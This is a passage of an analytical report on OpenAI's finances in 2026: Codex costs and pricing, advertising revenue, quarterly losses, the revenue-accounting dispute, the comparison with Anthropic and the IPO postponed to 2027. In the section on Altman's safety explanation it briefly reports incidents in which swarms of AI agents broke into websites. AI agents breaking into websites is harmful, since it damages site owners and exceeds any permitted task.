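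OpenAI spent about $30 of every $100 in revenue on computing for paying users, and about $67 on direct costs in total. Free users presumably account for much of the difference, although the two figures cover different periods and may count costs differently. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spent about $2.9 billion on computing for 910 million free users, which it says is included in the 33%. That is only about $3 a person, but OpenAI earned almost nothing from them.

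Almost any paid product has a higher margin than free chat. If the redesign leads a free user to pay $20 a month for a plan that includes Codex, OpenAI's gross margin rises even if that person uses $12 of computing. In this sense the newspaper's description is reasonable and fits the idea of ChatGPT as a gateway.

The description is doubtful when the comparison is with paid chat. Agents need more computing than chat, and Huxiu's June article lists cost among Codex's unsolved problems. Fortune (2026) reported in March that weekly Codex users had more than tripled since the release of a new model, while the tokens Codex processed each week had grown fivefold. The average user was therefore consuming up to two-thirds more. That growth raises costs, but it brings in more revenue only if the customer's plan charges by use rather than a flat monthly fee.

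Wombatech's June guide, *Codex Pricing (2026)*, estimates that a typical Codex session costs $0.50 to $2.00 at API prices. A Plus subscriber who runs one session on each of 20 working days would therefore use roughly $10 to $40 of service for a $20 monthly fee. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its API prices, so it may still make money on this subscriber, but it keeps much more of the $20 from someone who only asks ChatGPT an occasional question.

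The five-hour and weekly limits exist partly to contain this problem, but they proved hard to get right in July. Within 48 hours of the redesign's launch, traffic reached about twice its previous peak, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI kept the five-hour limit suspended, and it reset everyone's usage allowance to encourage people to try the new model. Its engineers also found ways to run the models more efficiently, which let OpenAI give each subscriber about 10% more capacity. OpenAI reduced the amount of text Codex could process at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 because the higher limit had caused unexpected billing problems. Morph reports that the five-hour limit returned for Plus subscribers on 25 August.

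With these choices, OpenAI put gaining users ahead of margin, at least for a few weeks. Subscribers got more computing for the same fee, and OpenAI covered the cost. That could still raise revenue later if people who come to rely on an agent buy a larger plan.

Companies that pay by the token are safer customers for OpenAI, because their bills rise with its costs. But the price of a token has fallen fast. In June, according to Wombatech, GPT-5.5 cost 125 credits per million tokens read and 750 per million written. In December, GPT-6.2 Sol cost 60% less for reading and two-thirds less for writing. The price of a task that reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 20,000 fell from 27.5 credits ($1.10) to 10 credits ($0.40). OpenAI also sells another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at four times the price of Sol, so some customers will have spent their savings on better results.

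OpenAI's margins can rise even as its prices fall, provided its costs fall faster. In August Friar told shareholders that the company's newest model was 54% more efficient at agentic coding, The Next Web reported. But prices are clearly under downward pressure. Friar also said that business customers had begun to focus on "cost per unit of intelligence" instead of letting staff use as much AI as they liked. Taylor said in July that heavy users of Claude Code had "ended up with a very high bill" and looked for an alternative. OpenAI could lose customers it wins on price if a rival becomes cheaper.

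Published figures don't show whether Codex has a higher or lower margin than a Plus subscription used only for chat. One reason to guess that it's lower is that, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's cost of running its models quadrupled in 2025, partly because unexpectedly high demand forced it to buy expensive computing at short notice. Sudden growth in the use of agents could easily cause the same problem again.

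### Advertising as another way to earn from free users

If free users held down OpenAI's margins, the company could show them ads instead of steering them towards agents. Altman had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling" and said it would be a last resort, but OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Friar defended the ads at Davos partly by citing the need to "create a strong business model", Bloomberg Law reported. OpenAI made this change despite Altman's stated dislike and gave a financial reason for it, which makes it easier to believe that money also influenced the redesign a few months later.

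By August, OpenAI's six-month-old advertising business was bringing in $1 billion in annualised revenue. That was rapid growth, but the revenue was only about 2.5% of OpenAI's total at the time and would have covered roughly a third of PitchBook's estimate of what free users cost.

Subscriptions can raise as much as advertising from far fewer people. OpenAI would need about 4.2 million additional Plus subscribers to earn $1 billion a year, or fewer than one in 200 of its free users. At $150 a month, the middle of its estimate for Codex, it would need only about 560,000 developers. These comparisons leave out costs, which favour advertising. OpenAI pays to answer free users whether or not it shows them an ad, so it probably keeps most of the ad revenue. Each new developer on Codex, however, adds a large computing bill.

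Advertising and agents also call for somewhat different product designs. Ads earn more when people spend longer looking at ChatGPT, while an agent is most useful when its user can go and do something else. OpenAI could do both, by showing ads to people who would never subscribe and offering Codex to those who might. But if it mainly wanted better margins from its existing audience, it could have built more of the product around advertising. Giving Codex the prominent place makes more sense as an attempt to increase revenue per customer, even at the risk of a lower margin on each sale.

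## OpenAI's revenue and losses in 2026

Premise 3 of the argument is that OpenAI needed the money. Its results look much more like those of a company that has plenty of cash for now, but has made plans that only very fast growth can pay for, than those of a company running out of cash.

The public still can't read OpenAI's accounts, because its draft registration statement is confidential. Nearly every figure comes from investor briefings that unnamed people described or showed to journalists. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, warns that leaked figures for AI start-ups often rest on non-standard measures. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter are more reliable, because it published them in a filing for its own listing.

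### Results before the June report

OpenAI confirmed the super-app in March, so its leaders had the results for 2025, and perhaps for the first weeks of 2026, when they chose it. Friar's figure of more than $20 billion for 2025 was annualised, and actual revenue was lower. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier, which was therefore roughly $3.8 billion. If revenue never fell from one quarter to the next, the total for 2025 was at most about $17 billion, and probably a good deal less.

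OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 was $8.5 billion, meaning it paid out that much more cash than its business took in. This third-hand figure comes from *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026), a short article that cites the Financial Times.

OpenAI also missed its 2025 gross-margin target by 13 percentage points. For every $10 billion of revenue, it had $1.3 billion less than planned for research, salaries and other expenses.

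OpenAI's first quarter of 2026 was worse than the public knew in June. Revenue was $5.7 billion and the operating loss, including stock compensation, was $9.3 billion, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Operating costs were therefore about $15 billion, or $2.63 for each dollar of revenue. The Journal published the loss only in August, but OpenAI's executives would have seen it in the spring, after they announced the super-app and before the Financial Times described it.

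OpenAI had also signed very large computing contracts on the assumption that it would soon earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, CBINEWS reports. First-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, came to about $23 billion, and even $200 billion a year would be almost nine times that.

The best-known total for OpenAI's computing is $750 billion, which dates from slightly after the June report and is described differently by the sources. 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026) links to a 23 July report that OpenAI had sharply raised its computing budget for the years to 2030, to that amount. By December, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of another Journal story, described about $750 billion of commitments to the end of the decade. The difference matters because OpenAI can cut a budget when sales disappoint, but has to honour or renegotiate a contract. The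 $750 billion may include both budgeted spending and contractual commitments.

If OpenAI spread that sum evenly over the four and a half years from July 2026, it would spend about $167 billion a year on computing alone. Its budget was smaller when it chose the redesign, but its planned spending already clearly exceeded its income.

### The second and third quarters

OpenAI began releasing the redesign on 9 July, so the second quarter, from April to June, is the last one without it. Revenue was $6.7 billion, 18% more than in the first quarter. CBINEWS reports that some shareholders were disappointed because they had hoped OpenAI would be closing the gap with Anthropic faster. The operating loss, including pay in shares, grew by 32% to $12.3 billion because spending rose by $4 billion while revenue rose by only $1 billion.

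Revenue then rose by almost 50% in the third quarter, to about $10 billion. OpenAI gave investors the results on a call on 10 November. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and the Bloomberg story in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) each cited a person familiar with the matter, possibly the same one. The Wall Street Journal had better evidence because, according to Dina, its reporter saw documents on the results.

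| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | Not reported | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Pay in shares | Not reported | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Operating loss including pay in shares | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| Operating costs including pay in shares | 15.0 | 19.0 | 23.5 |
| Costs for each $1 of revenue | $2.63 | $2.84 | $2.35 |

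The $2.6 billion figure for share-based pay comes from an unnamed source quoted by the Journal, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The $2.2 billion figure for the second quarter is the difference between the losses above and below it in the table.

OpenAI's losses with and without share-based pay are easy to confuse. In August the Journal reported a second-quarter loss of $12.3 billion, including share-based pay. In November it reported a loss of $10.1 billion for the same quarter, excluding that pay. Comparing August's $12.3 billion with November's $10.9 billion would suggest that losses had fallen, when they had risen on both measures. Some coverage made this mistake more likely by not saying that the $10.9 billion excluded share-based pay. Landymore, for example, calls it simply the operating loss.

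OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, even as its losses grew in dollars. This means that its adjusted operating loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) notes that the margins imply the dollar losses: 150% of $6.7 billion is about $10.1 billion, and 109% of $10 billion is $10.9 billion. The dollar losses are therefore only as exact as the rounded revenue figures.

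The adjusted loss grew in dollars but shrank as a share of revenue because revenue grew faster than costs in percentage terms but by less in dollars. Adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, or 24%, from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, or 49%. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra cost, or about $1.36 including stock-based pay. The loss will keep growing until each extra dollar of revenue comes with less than a dollar of extra cost.

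The $1.24 includes not only the cost of serving additional customers but also research, training new models, salaries and marketing, much of which OpenAI would have paid for even if sales hadn't grown. It is quite possible that new Codex customers were profitable and that OpenAI spent the proceeds, and more, on its next models. The drop from the second quarter, when each extra dollar of revenue came with $4 of extra cost, is encouraging for the company.

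OpenAI's revenue growth seems to have stopped after September. Annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Forlini describes. This implies that OpenAI had expected around $62 billion. If revenue had kept growing by 49% a quarter and adjusted costs by 24%, OpenAI would have roughly broken even in the third quarter of 2027. That is not a realistic forecast, because quarterly revenue would by then have been almost $50 billion.

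OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue may look healthy even though sales stopped growing in October. At a steady annual rate of $50 billion, the quarter would bring in $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third quarter, because the third quarter began at a much lower rate. An investor who saw only quarterly totals in a prospectus could miss that growth had stopped.

### The October dispute over annualised revenue

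On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put its annualised revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of September. The newspaper cited documents that OpenAI's investors had received, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. In September, other outlets had reported annualised revenue of about $70 billion, also based on information for investors.

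Investors in other companies were alarmed. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day, while Oracle fell 5.5% and CoreWeave fell 8%. Oracle has multibillion-dollar contracts with OpenAI and CoreWeave rents out computers for AI, so investors who doubt OpenAI's income quickly start to doubt theirs too.

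An unnamed person gave CNBC OpenAI's explanation of the two figures. CNBC's earlier figure of $68 billion included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners so that investors could compare the company with Anthropic. The $50 billion figure was net, counting only OpenAI's share of those sales. OpenAI also tried to reassure investors with a target for annualised revenue (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*).

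For *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) heard the same explanation from sources and asked Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, how the two methods work. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service and the provider keeps $20 (an invented figure). Anthropic's method lets it record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's $20 as an expense. For certain sales of this kind, OpenAI records only its own $80 share as revenue. Either way, the AI company is left with $80. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on details such as who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service.

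OpenAI's explanation is consistent with its reported revenue. According to Wheatley, OpenAI also told the prospective investors that its annualised revenue had grown by 77% during the third quarter. If annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $28 billion at the end of June. Assuming steady growth, the average annual rate was $39 billion, or $9.8 billion for the quarter, close to the $10 billion that OpenAI reported a month later. The same calculation with $68 billion gives $13.3 billion. The $50 billion figure clearly fits the reported revenue better, and Blake is right to attribute the gap to methodology rather than a collapse.

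It is less clear how well OpenAI had informed people. Landymore says the $50 billion was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before. Mills's sources said that investors had wanted a figure comparable with Anthropic's. If so, at least some investors understood what the larger figure measured. Most readers of the September headlines did not, and it made OpenAI look 36% bigger.

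Annualised revenue can cause this kind of confusion even without partners. A company can calculate it by scaling up revenue from a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which it uses. Mills notes that investors in public companies prefer revenue that a company has already earned. OpenAI would face tougher questions of this kind in a listing.

### The comparison with Anthropic

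Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter results in a public filing on 2 November:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result without adjustments | Loss of about $13.5 billion | Loss of $567 million |
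| Where the figures come from | Leaked briefings and documents | Public filing |

Anthropic's adjusted profit is 15% of its revenue and about $3.1 billion better than its unadjusted result, which shows how much a company can leave out of an adjusted figure. Share-based pay probably accounts for much of the difference, since Anthropic excluded it from earlier figures for investors.

Anthropic's revenue lead is partly due to accounting differences. OpenAI's gross figure for September was 1.36 times its net figure ($68 billion against $50 billion). If that ratio held throughout the quarter, OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method would have been about $13.6 billion. Anthropic's lead would then be $3.4 billion, about half the gap in the headline figures.

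Accounting methods explain almost none of the difference in losses. If OpenAI counted partner sales in full, its revenue and costs would rise by the same amount, so its adjusted loss would still be $10.9 billion. Its margin would improve from −109% to about −80%, still far below Anthropic's 15%.

The contrast was sharper in the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% to $11.6 billion and passed OpenAI's for the first time. Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating profit of about $559 million, according to 金融界's *AI竞赛进入“ROI决胜期”* (2026). OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% that quarter, and the company lost more than it earned. This put pressure on OpenAI that ample cash could not relieve, because investors who had been told to expect spectacular growth could now see it at another company.

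Anthropic's accounts also show that leaked forecasts can be wrong. In August, according to the same article, Anthropic was expected to make an operating profit of more than $1 billion in the third quarter under standard accounting rules. The filing instead showed an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's public accounts could differ from leaked forecasts by a similar amount, in either direction.

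### Losses, cash and the cost of the plan

A company's operating loss compares the revenue and costs of a period, whenever the money actually moves. Cash can move much earlier, much later or not at all:

- Pay in shares adds to the operating loss but uses no cash.
- If OpenAI buys $5 billion of computers that will last five years, its cash falls by $5 billion at once, but its operating loss grows by only about $1 billion a year.
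- A customer who pays $240 in December for a year of ChatGPT adds $240 to OpenAI's cash that month and $20 to its revenue.

OpenAI could therefore lose $10.9 billion in a quarter and burn noticeably more or less cash than that, but the two measures seem to have been fairly close in 2026. According to Forlini, The Information reported in early December that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion over the year, more than it had previously forecast. That averages about $11 billion a quarter and is more than five times the cash burn Blake gives for 2025.

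OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, 박 reports, enough to last almost three years at the 2026 rate. Much of that presumably came from the $122 billion funding round announced in March. OpenAI was losing a great deal of money when the Financial Times described the redesign in June, but it was in no danger of running out soon. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it had to rebuild ChatGPT that summer to pay its bills.

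Blake, again citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's projected cash burn at about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Excluding the $45 billion for 2026, OpenAI would burn another $233 billion over the following four years, or about $58 billion a year. At that rate, its cash would last until roughly the beginning of 2029, and it would have to raise more than $110 billion from investors or lenders to reach the end of 2030.

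That projection assumes enormous revenue growth. If OpenAI spends $750 billion on computing over about the same period and burns only $278 billion, customers have to supply at least $470 billion, and more once salaries and other costs are included. This is a rough estimate, because the two forecasts may come from different versions of the plan. If revenue fell 20% short of even that minimum, the same percentage as the reported miss in November, OpenAI would have to find about $94 billion elsewhere or cancel that much spending.

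OpenAI had based its plans on faster growth than its existing products delivered in the first half of 2026, and it would need investors to keep covering the shortfall in the meantime. Faster growth would bring in some of the money directly and make investors more willing to provide the rest.

The second effect was probably more important in the short run. To cover a cash burn of $45 billion, OpenAI would need 25 million additional Codex developers paying $150 a month each, even if they cost nothing to serve. No redesign was likely to achieve that within a year. A few million more developers could still have raised OpenAI's growth rate enough for investors to notice.

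OpenAI's accounts can't explain why it chose this product. The same financial pressure would also have been a reason to raise prices, release a separate coding app or expand advertising, and OpenAI had already expanded advertising.

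## The listing planned for 2026 and moved to 2027

Premise 4 is that the listing set a deadline for the redesign. OpenAI never announced a date, and most of the dates journalists reported were the earliest possible ones. In June, several outlets mentioned September, but that is hard to reconcile with a July launch meant to improve the accounts. A listing in the last weeks of 2026 fits much better, and OpenAI's leaders may well have had one in mind when they settled on the super-app in March. But by the time they released it, the New York Times had reported that they were leaning towards 2027.

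### How the 2026 plan took shape

In January the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was aiming to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company had begun informal talks with Wall Street banks and hired new finance executives to prepare. OpenAI was then valued at $500 billion and had said it did not expect to make a profit until 2030. The Journal's report came out about seven weeks before OpenAI confirmed the super-app. If it was accurate, executives were already thinking about a listing when they chose their product priorities for the year.

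OpenAI then raised $122 billion privately in its March funding round, at a valuation of $852 billion, which reduced its need to list. Ghaffary and Lipschultz noted that this far exceeded what SpaceX was expected to raise in its planned listing, which was more than $75 billion.

Press reports give other valuations for the March round. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) uses $730 billion, while TechSpot's *OpenAI is going public and overhauling ChatGPT at the same time* (2026) mentions a plan to raise about $110 billion at roughly $840 billion. These figures are consistent if $730 billion was the company's agreed value before the new money arrived. Adding the planned $110 billion gives $840 billion, and adding the final $122 billion instead gives $852 billion. The choice of figure affects how large later increases look, because $1.5 trillion is about double $730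 billion, as Dina writes, but only 76% more than $852 billion.

In early April, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, a Bloomberg opinion column, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in late 2026 or early 2027. Olson saw both companies' recent launches as preparation for the stock market, which is a version of premise 4. But Olson thought everything depended, for OpenAI, on a forthcoming model codenamed Spud, because ChatGPT was losing consumers to Google's Gemini and Anthropic was taking business sales from OpenAI.

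By 20 May the plan was more definite. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) cited one person familiar with the plan as saying that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley and wanted to list in the fall. The confidential filing could come "as soon as Friday", 22 May. OpenAI said only that it regularly evaluated "a range of strategic options".

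### The confidential filing

OpenAI announced the filing on Monday 8 June, more than two weeks after that Friday. It had apparently filed only shortly before the announcement, since Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI prepares breakthrough* (2026), an Italian summary of the Financial Times report, still described the company as preparing to file.

OpenAI gave little indication of when it would list, saying that "it may be a while" because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". It called the decision "a complicated set of tradeoffs". A company that expected to sell shares within three months would have had little reason to warn investors of a wait, although caution has no downside at this stage and lawyers usually encourage it.

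OpenAI announced its filing one day after the Financial Times described the redesign, and TechSpot treated the two stories as parts of one effort. The closeness of the dates is weak evidence for that, because the expectation of a leak set the date of OpenAI's announcement and the Financial Times chose when to publish its report. OpenAI's explanation is quoted in the headline of an Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

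Anthropic had announced its confidential filing on 1 June, shortly after raising $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. Michael Ashley Schulman, a partner at the investment firm Cerity Partners, told Reuters that OpenAI was "keeping options open as Anthropic edged ahead", TechSpot reported. Bloomberg had reported OpenAI's preparations 12 days before Anthropic's announcement, so the announcement can't have prompted them, but it may have made OpenAI less willing to wait before filing.

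### The September date

On the same day as the Financial Times report, Tech Times' *OpenAI Targets An IPO As Soon As September* (2026) said that the company was "targeting a public debut as soon as September 2026". Two days later TechSpot, citing Reuters, wrote that an offering "could come as early as September" and might value OpenAI at up to $1 trillion.

Russian summaries of the Financial Times report were less specific about the listing date but more definite about the motive. Life.ru's *OpenAI превратит ChatGPT в «суперприложение»* (2026) placed the listing in the second half of the year. Захарова's *OpenAI готовит ChatGPT к масштабной реформе*, published on the state broadcaster's news site Vesti, stated as fact that it would take place then. *OpenAI готовит крупнейшее обновление ChatGPT* (2026), from the advertising trade site Sostav.ru, gave no date and called the listing only "possible",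 but said the changes to ChatGPT were directly linked to the listing and to the task of raising revenue.

Life.ru and Захарова also cite Sottiaux as the source for the news of an overhaul before the listing, so a reader could easily conclude that Sottiaux had confirmed a link between the two. This looks like a summarising error, because neither article quotes Sottiaux on anything except a personal agent for life and work. If Sottiaux did make the link, it would be the only case of an OpenAI executive connecting the redesign to the listing on the record.

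| Date of report, 2026 | Reported by | Expected listing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 7 April | Olson | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| 20 May | Bloomberg Law | Sometime in the fall |
| 7 June | Goria, on the Financial Times report | Later this year |
| 7 June | Life.ru, on the same report | Second half of 2026 |
| 7 June | Tech Times | As soon as September |
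| 8 June | Ghaffary and Lipschultz | As soon as in the fall |
| 9 June | TechSpot, citing Reuters | As early as September |

These dates don't really conflict. In a report published in June, "later this year" and "the second half of 2026" mean almost the same thing. If "fall" loosely means September to November, September is its first month. The accounts from May and June would all be true of a company that hoped to list between September and December and had not picked a month.

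September was therefore most likely the earliest date that OpenAI or its banks considered feasible. "Targeting" suggests more commitment, but Tech Times qualified it with "as soon as" in both the article and the headline. Such dates can slip, as the confidential filing did when it was expected "as soon as Friday" and came on a Monday two and a half weeks later.

### What a September listing would have required

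A road show usually lasts one to two weeks, and the public filing must come at least 15 days before it starts. If OpenAI had wanted its shares to begin trading on Thursday 24 September, after eight working days of investor meetings, the road show would have started on Monday 14 September and the filing would have been due by Friday 28 August. For trading on 10 September, the filing would have been due by about 14 August.

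So OpenAI would have needed to nearly finish the SEC's review by the middle or end of August, less than 12 weeks after it announced its confidential filing. That might have been possible, since SEC staff typically take about four weeks to send their first comments, which leaves time for two or three further rounds. But OpenAI's unusual corporate structure and enormous computing contracts were both likely to raise questions.

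Anthropic announced its draft filing a week before OpenAI did, and its shares started trading 171 days after its announcement. At the same pace, OpenAI would have listed in the last week of November.

OpenAI also showed few signs of preparing for a September listing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, cites a CNBC report from 26 June that the company had not set a date or held pre-IPO meetings with investors. Companies often hold such meetings before they file publicly, to find out roughly what large investors would pay. OpenAI could still have arranged them in July, so their absence doesn't rule out a September listing.

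The rules on accounts matter even more for premise 4. A company generally can't list in the United States with accounts more than about 135 days old. First-quarter accounts, which run to 31 March, would have been too old after mid-August, so a September prospectus would have needed accounts to 30 June.

Those accounts would have stopped nine days before the new ChatGPT came out. Investors would have seen the weak second quarter and no revenue from the redesign. OpenAI could have added preliminary figures for July, and it would have mentioned the rise in weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work. It could also have described itself as one platform instead of a collection of apps. But if the aim was to show investors higher revenue in September, a July launch came too late.

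A company listing late in the fourth quarter needs third-quarter results, because second-quarter accounts are usable only until about 11 November. The redesign came out near the start of the third quarter, the last full quarter that a 2026 prospectus could include. If OpenAI had launched it in October, a December prospectus would have included no full quarter with the new product.

| Time of listing | Latest accounts required | Full or nearly full quarters with the redesign |
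|---|---|---|
| September to about 11 November 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | None |
| Mid-November 2026 to mid-February 2027 | Third quarter of 2026 | One |
| Mid-February to mid-May 2027 | Full year 2026, audited | Two |
| Mid-May to the end of June 2027 | First quarter of 2027 | Three |

The best case for premise 4 is that OpenAI's leaders chose the super-app when the press expected a listing in the fourth quarter, and released it just in time to affect one quarter's results before then. This falls well short of proof, because any company that finished the product in early July would have launched it then, and Brockman had estimated about the same date in the spring without mentioning a listing.

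### How the listing moved to 2027

On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards postponing the listing until 2027. iMasters' *OpenAI adia IPO bilionário e coloca o Codex no centro da disputa* (2026), a Brazilian article for software developers, attributes the report to three people involved in the company's deliberations. That is better sourcing than the May report of a fall debut, which relied on one person. On 26 June Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a listing as late as 2027, possibly after Anthropic's.

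Dina reports that after the news, shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13% in a day. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley shares also slipped, since a delayed listing means delayed fees. OpenAI clearly faced outside pressure to list soon. Its leaders seem to have been prepared to disappoint these investors, which they could do because they had the money from March.

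OpenAI still launched the redesign two weeks after the New York Times report. This is weak evidence that the listing wasn't driving the schedule, since a postponement would have given OpenAI a reason to slow down. It is weak because the product was nearly ready by late June, and companies rarely hold back finished software because they have more time to sell shares. The newspaper's sources also described a leaning rather than a decision, so OpenAI could still have returned to a 2026 date if the launch had gone very well.

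Friar told a staff meeting on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that the listing could come earlier if growth held up.

Under that condition, the listing date depended on OpenAI's growth, which is the reverse of premise 4, where the date determined when OpenAI needed to grow. A redesign that raised revenue could still have been meant to help the listing, by letting OpenAI list sooner or at a better price. But OpenAI would then have wanted the redesign as early as possible, whatever month the banks had in mind, so the listing would not explain why the redesign came in July.

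Friar also told staff that Anthropic might list first, perhaps in September, and that this was fine because OpenAI could follow its own timeline. *오픈AI, 상장 내년으로 늦추나?* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of a CNBC report, adds that Friar called an IPO a milestone and just another way to raise money, and said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. Some optimism is unsurprising, since Friar was reassuring employees, many of whom presumably own shares that are hard to sell until OpenAI lists. But the point about flexibility is consistent with the company's cash.

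Asked in an interview on Friday 11 September whether the listing had moved to 2027, Altman replied, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Brockman said at a Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* narrowed the listing date to the first half of 2027, without naming a source. OpenAI had been giving people a 2027 date since August, so this was not the further delay that the headline suggests.

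If OpenAI lists between mid-February and June, its prospectus will include two or three quarters with the redesign, which will help only if those quarters are good. The accounts will include the strong third quarter, but also the months since September, in which annualised revenue seems to have stopped growing.

### Altman's appeal to safety

Altman attributed the delay to safety rather than money. "Given everything happening with safety", he told Fortune, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety, on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and on cooperation between the industry and governments. He also said that OpenAI had accepted its complicated nonprofit structure so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business". Such decisions may be harder for a publicly traded company.

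Ma describes recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had broken into websites. That week, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. A slowdown would delay new models and might reduce revenue growth, which would be difficult to explain to new shareholders.

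But the safety concerns of September can't explain why OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 in June, or why Friar told staff in August to expect a 2027 listing. The reasons reported from those earlier discussions were financial. OpenAI said in June that some things are easier to do as a private company, which could have referred to safety but could equally have referred to spending heavily without having to defend each quarter's loss. Altman's explanation better accounts for ruling out the rest of 2026 than for the original change of plan.

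Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, calls the safety fears "deeply valid" but wonders whether it is easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. Garfinkle notes that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and that their chance to cash out now seemed far off. Garfinkle's mild doubt about the safety explanation is probably fair, because safety is a more attractive reason to give in public than a disappointing price. Altman could have believed in that reason and still been glad of the delay.

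### Price, markets and finances

According to Ma, the performance of SpaceX's shares was a top consideration in June. SpaceX had raised $85 billion in its listing. Its shares jumped, taking its valuation to $1.8 trillion, and then quickly fell. OpenAI's leaders, who were planning to list their own company within months, had just watched investors lose enthusiasm for another very large and heavily promoted technology company. Global markets were also unsettled, partly because of the war with Iran and higher oil prices.

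Altman also reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower price, holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, about 17% above the March valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI wanted to raise $50 billion, for example, it would have to give new shareholders 5.9% of the company at the March valuation, but only 5% at $1 trillion. The difference would be worth almost $9 billion to existing owners at the higher valuation. A listing below $852 billion would have left the investors who bought in at that valuation in March with a paper loss within the year.

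Anthropic's valuation of about $965 billion probably made a $1 trillion valuation more important to OpenAI, because a lower figure would have publicly confirmed that investors preferred Anthropic.

OpenAI's finances gave it good reason to doubt that it could get the price in 2026. When OpenAI announced its filing, Ghaffary and Lipschultz wrote that it had reportedly missed some internal targets for revenue and user growth, and that several important executives had left or stepped back. In November, Brockman acknowledged a slowdown in the first half of the year. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report by The Information that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. Investors would have seen those commitments in the prospectus alongside quarterly revenue of less than $7 billion.

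Price, markets and finances are connected, because slow growth and nervous markets both lower the price investors will pay. Together they explain the June change of plan better than safety does. They also give some support to the broader claim that revenue mattered to OpenAI's leaders, because a company that postpones its listing to get a higher valuation has an interest in faster sales growth in the meantime.

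### The private round in the autumn

On 15 September, four days after Altman's interview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks with large investors about a private funding round that would value it at $1.2 trillion. The investors had started the talks. The New York Times reported the next day that OpenAI believed it should be valued at $1.5 trillion or more, and that no decision had been made.

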